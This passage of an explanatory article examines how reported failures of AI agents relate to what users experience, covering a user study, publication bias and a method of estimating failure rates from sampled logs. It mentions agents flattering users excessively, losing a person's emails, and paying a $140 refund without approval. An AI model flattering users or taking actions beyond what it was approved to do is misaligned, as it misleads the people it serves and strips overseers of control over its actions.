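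Unlike most researchers who count incidents, they checked whether the counts reflect what users experience. They showed 73 regular users of agents short descriptions of the failures and asked whether each had happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' own recall was no better a guide. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers, so these numbers are also rough.

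In the same study, the most common longer-term remedy among people who had experienced a failure was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies they described. One participant began spelling out the limits of each task and checking every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The study did not measure whether the edited instructions worked.

### Which failures become public

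Published cases include only failures that someone noticed and chose to report. Grok's replies were visible to anyone on X. Yue works on AI safety at Meta, which made her lost emails news, and Shambaugh has a blog to publish on. If an agent pays a $140 refund without approval, the customer has no reason to complain. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice, so published cases may under-represent them.

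Companies also filter the evidence, because they decide which causes to investigate and which findings to publish. A faulty prompt is comfortable to announce because it suggests that the model itself is sound and the problem is over. Suppose prompts and training cause equally many failures, but companies publish one in ten of the failures caused by prompts and one in fifty of those caused by training. Five out of six published cases would then be failures caused by prompts. Nobody knows the real proportions, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows that companies do sometimes publish failures caused by training.

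These cases show that each kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory, and they record what people did about it. Neither collection includes a count of the tasks in which nothing went wrong, so neither can be used to estimate a failure rate. The shop could estimate the rate for its own agent by checking a random sample of large refunds from its log, whether or not anybody had complained. If three of 600 sampled refunds lacked approval, the true rate would probably be between 0.1% and 1.5%.
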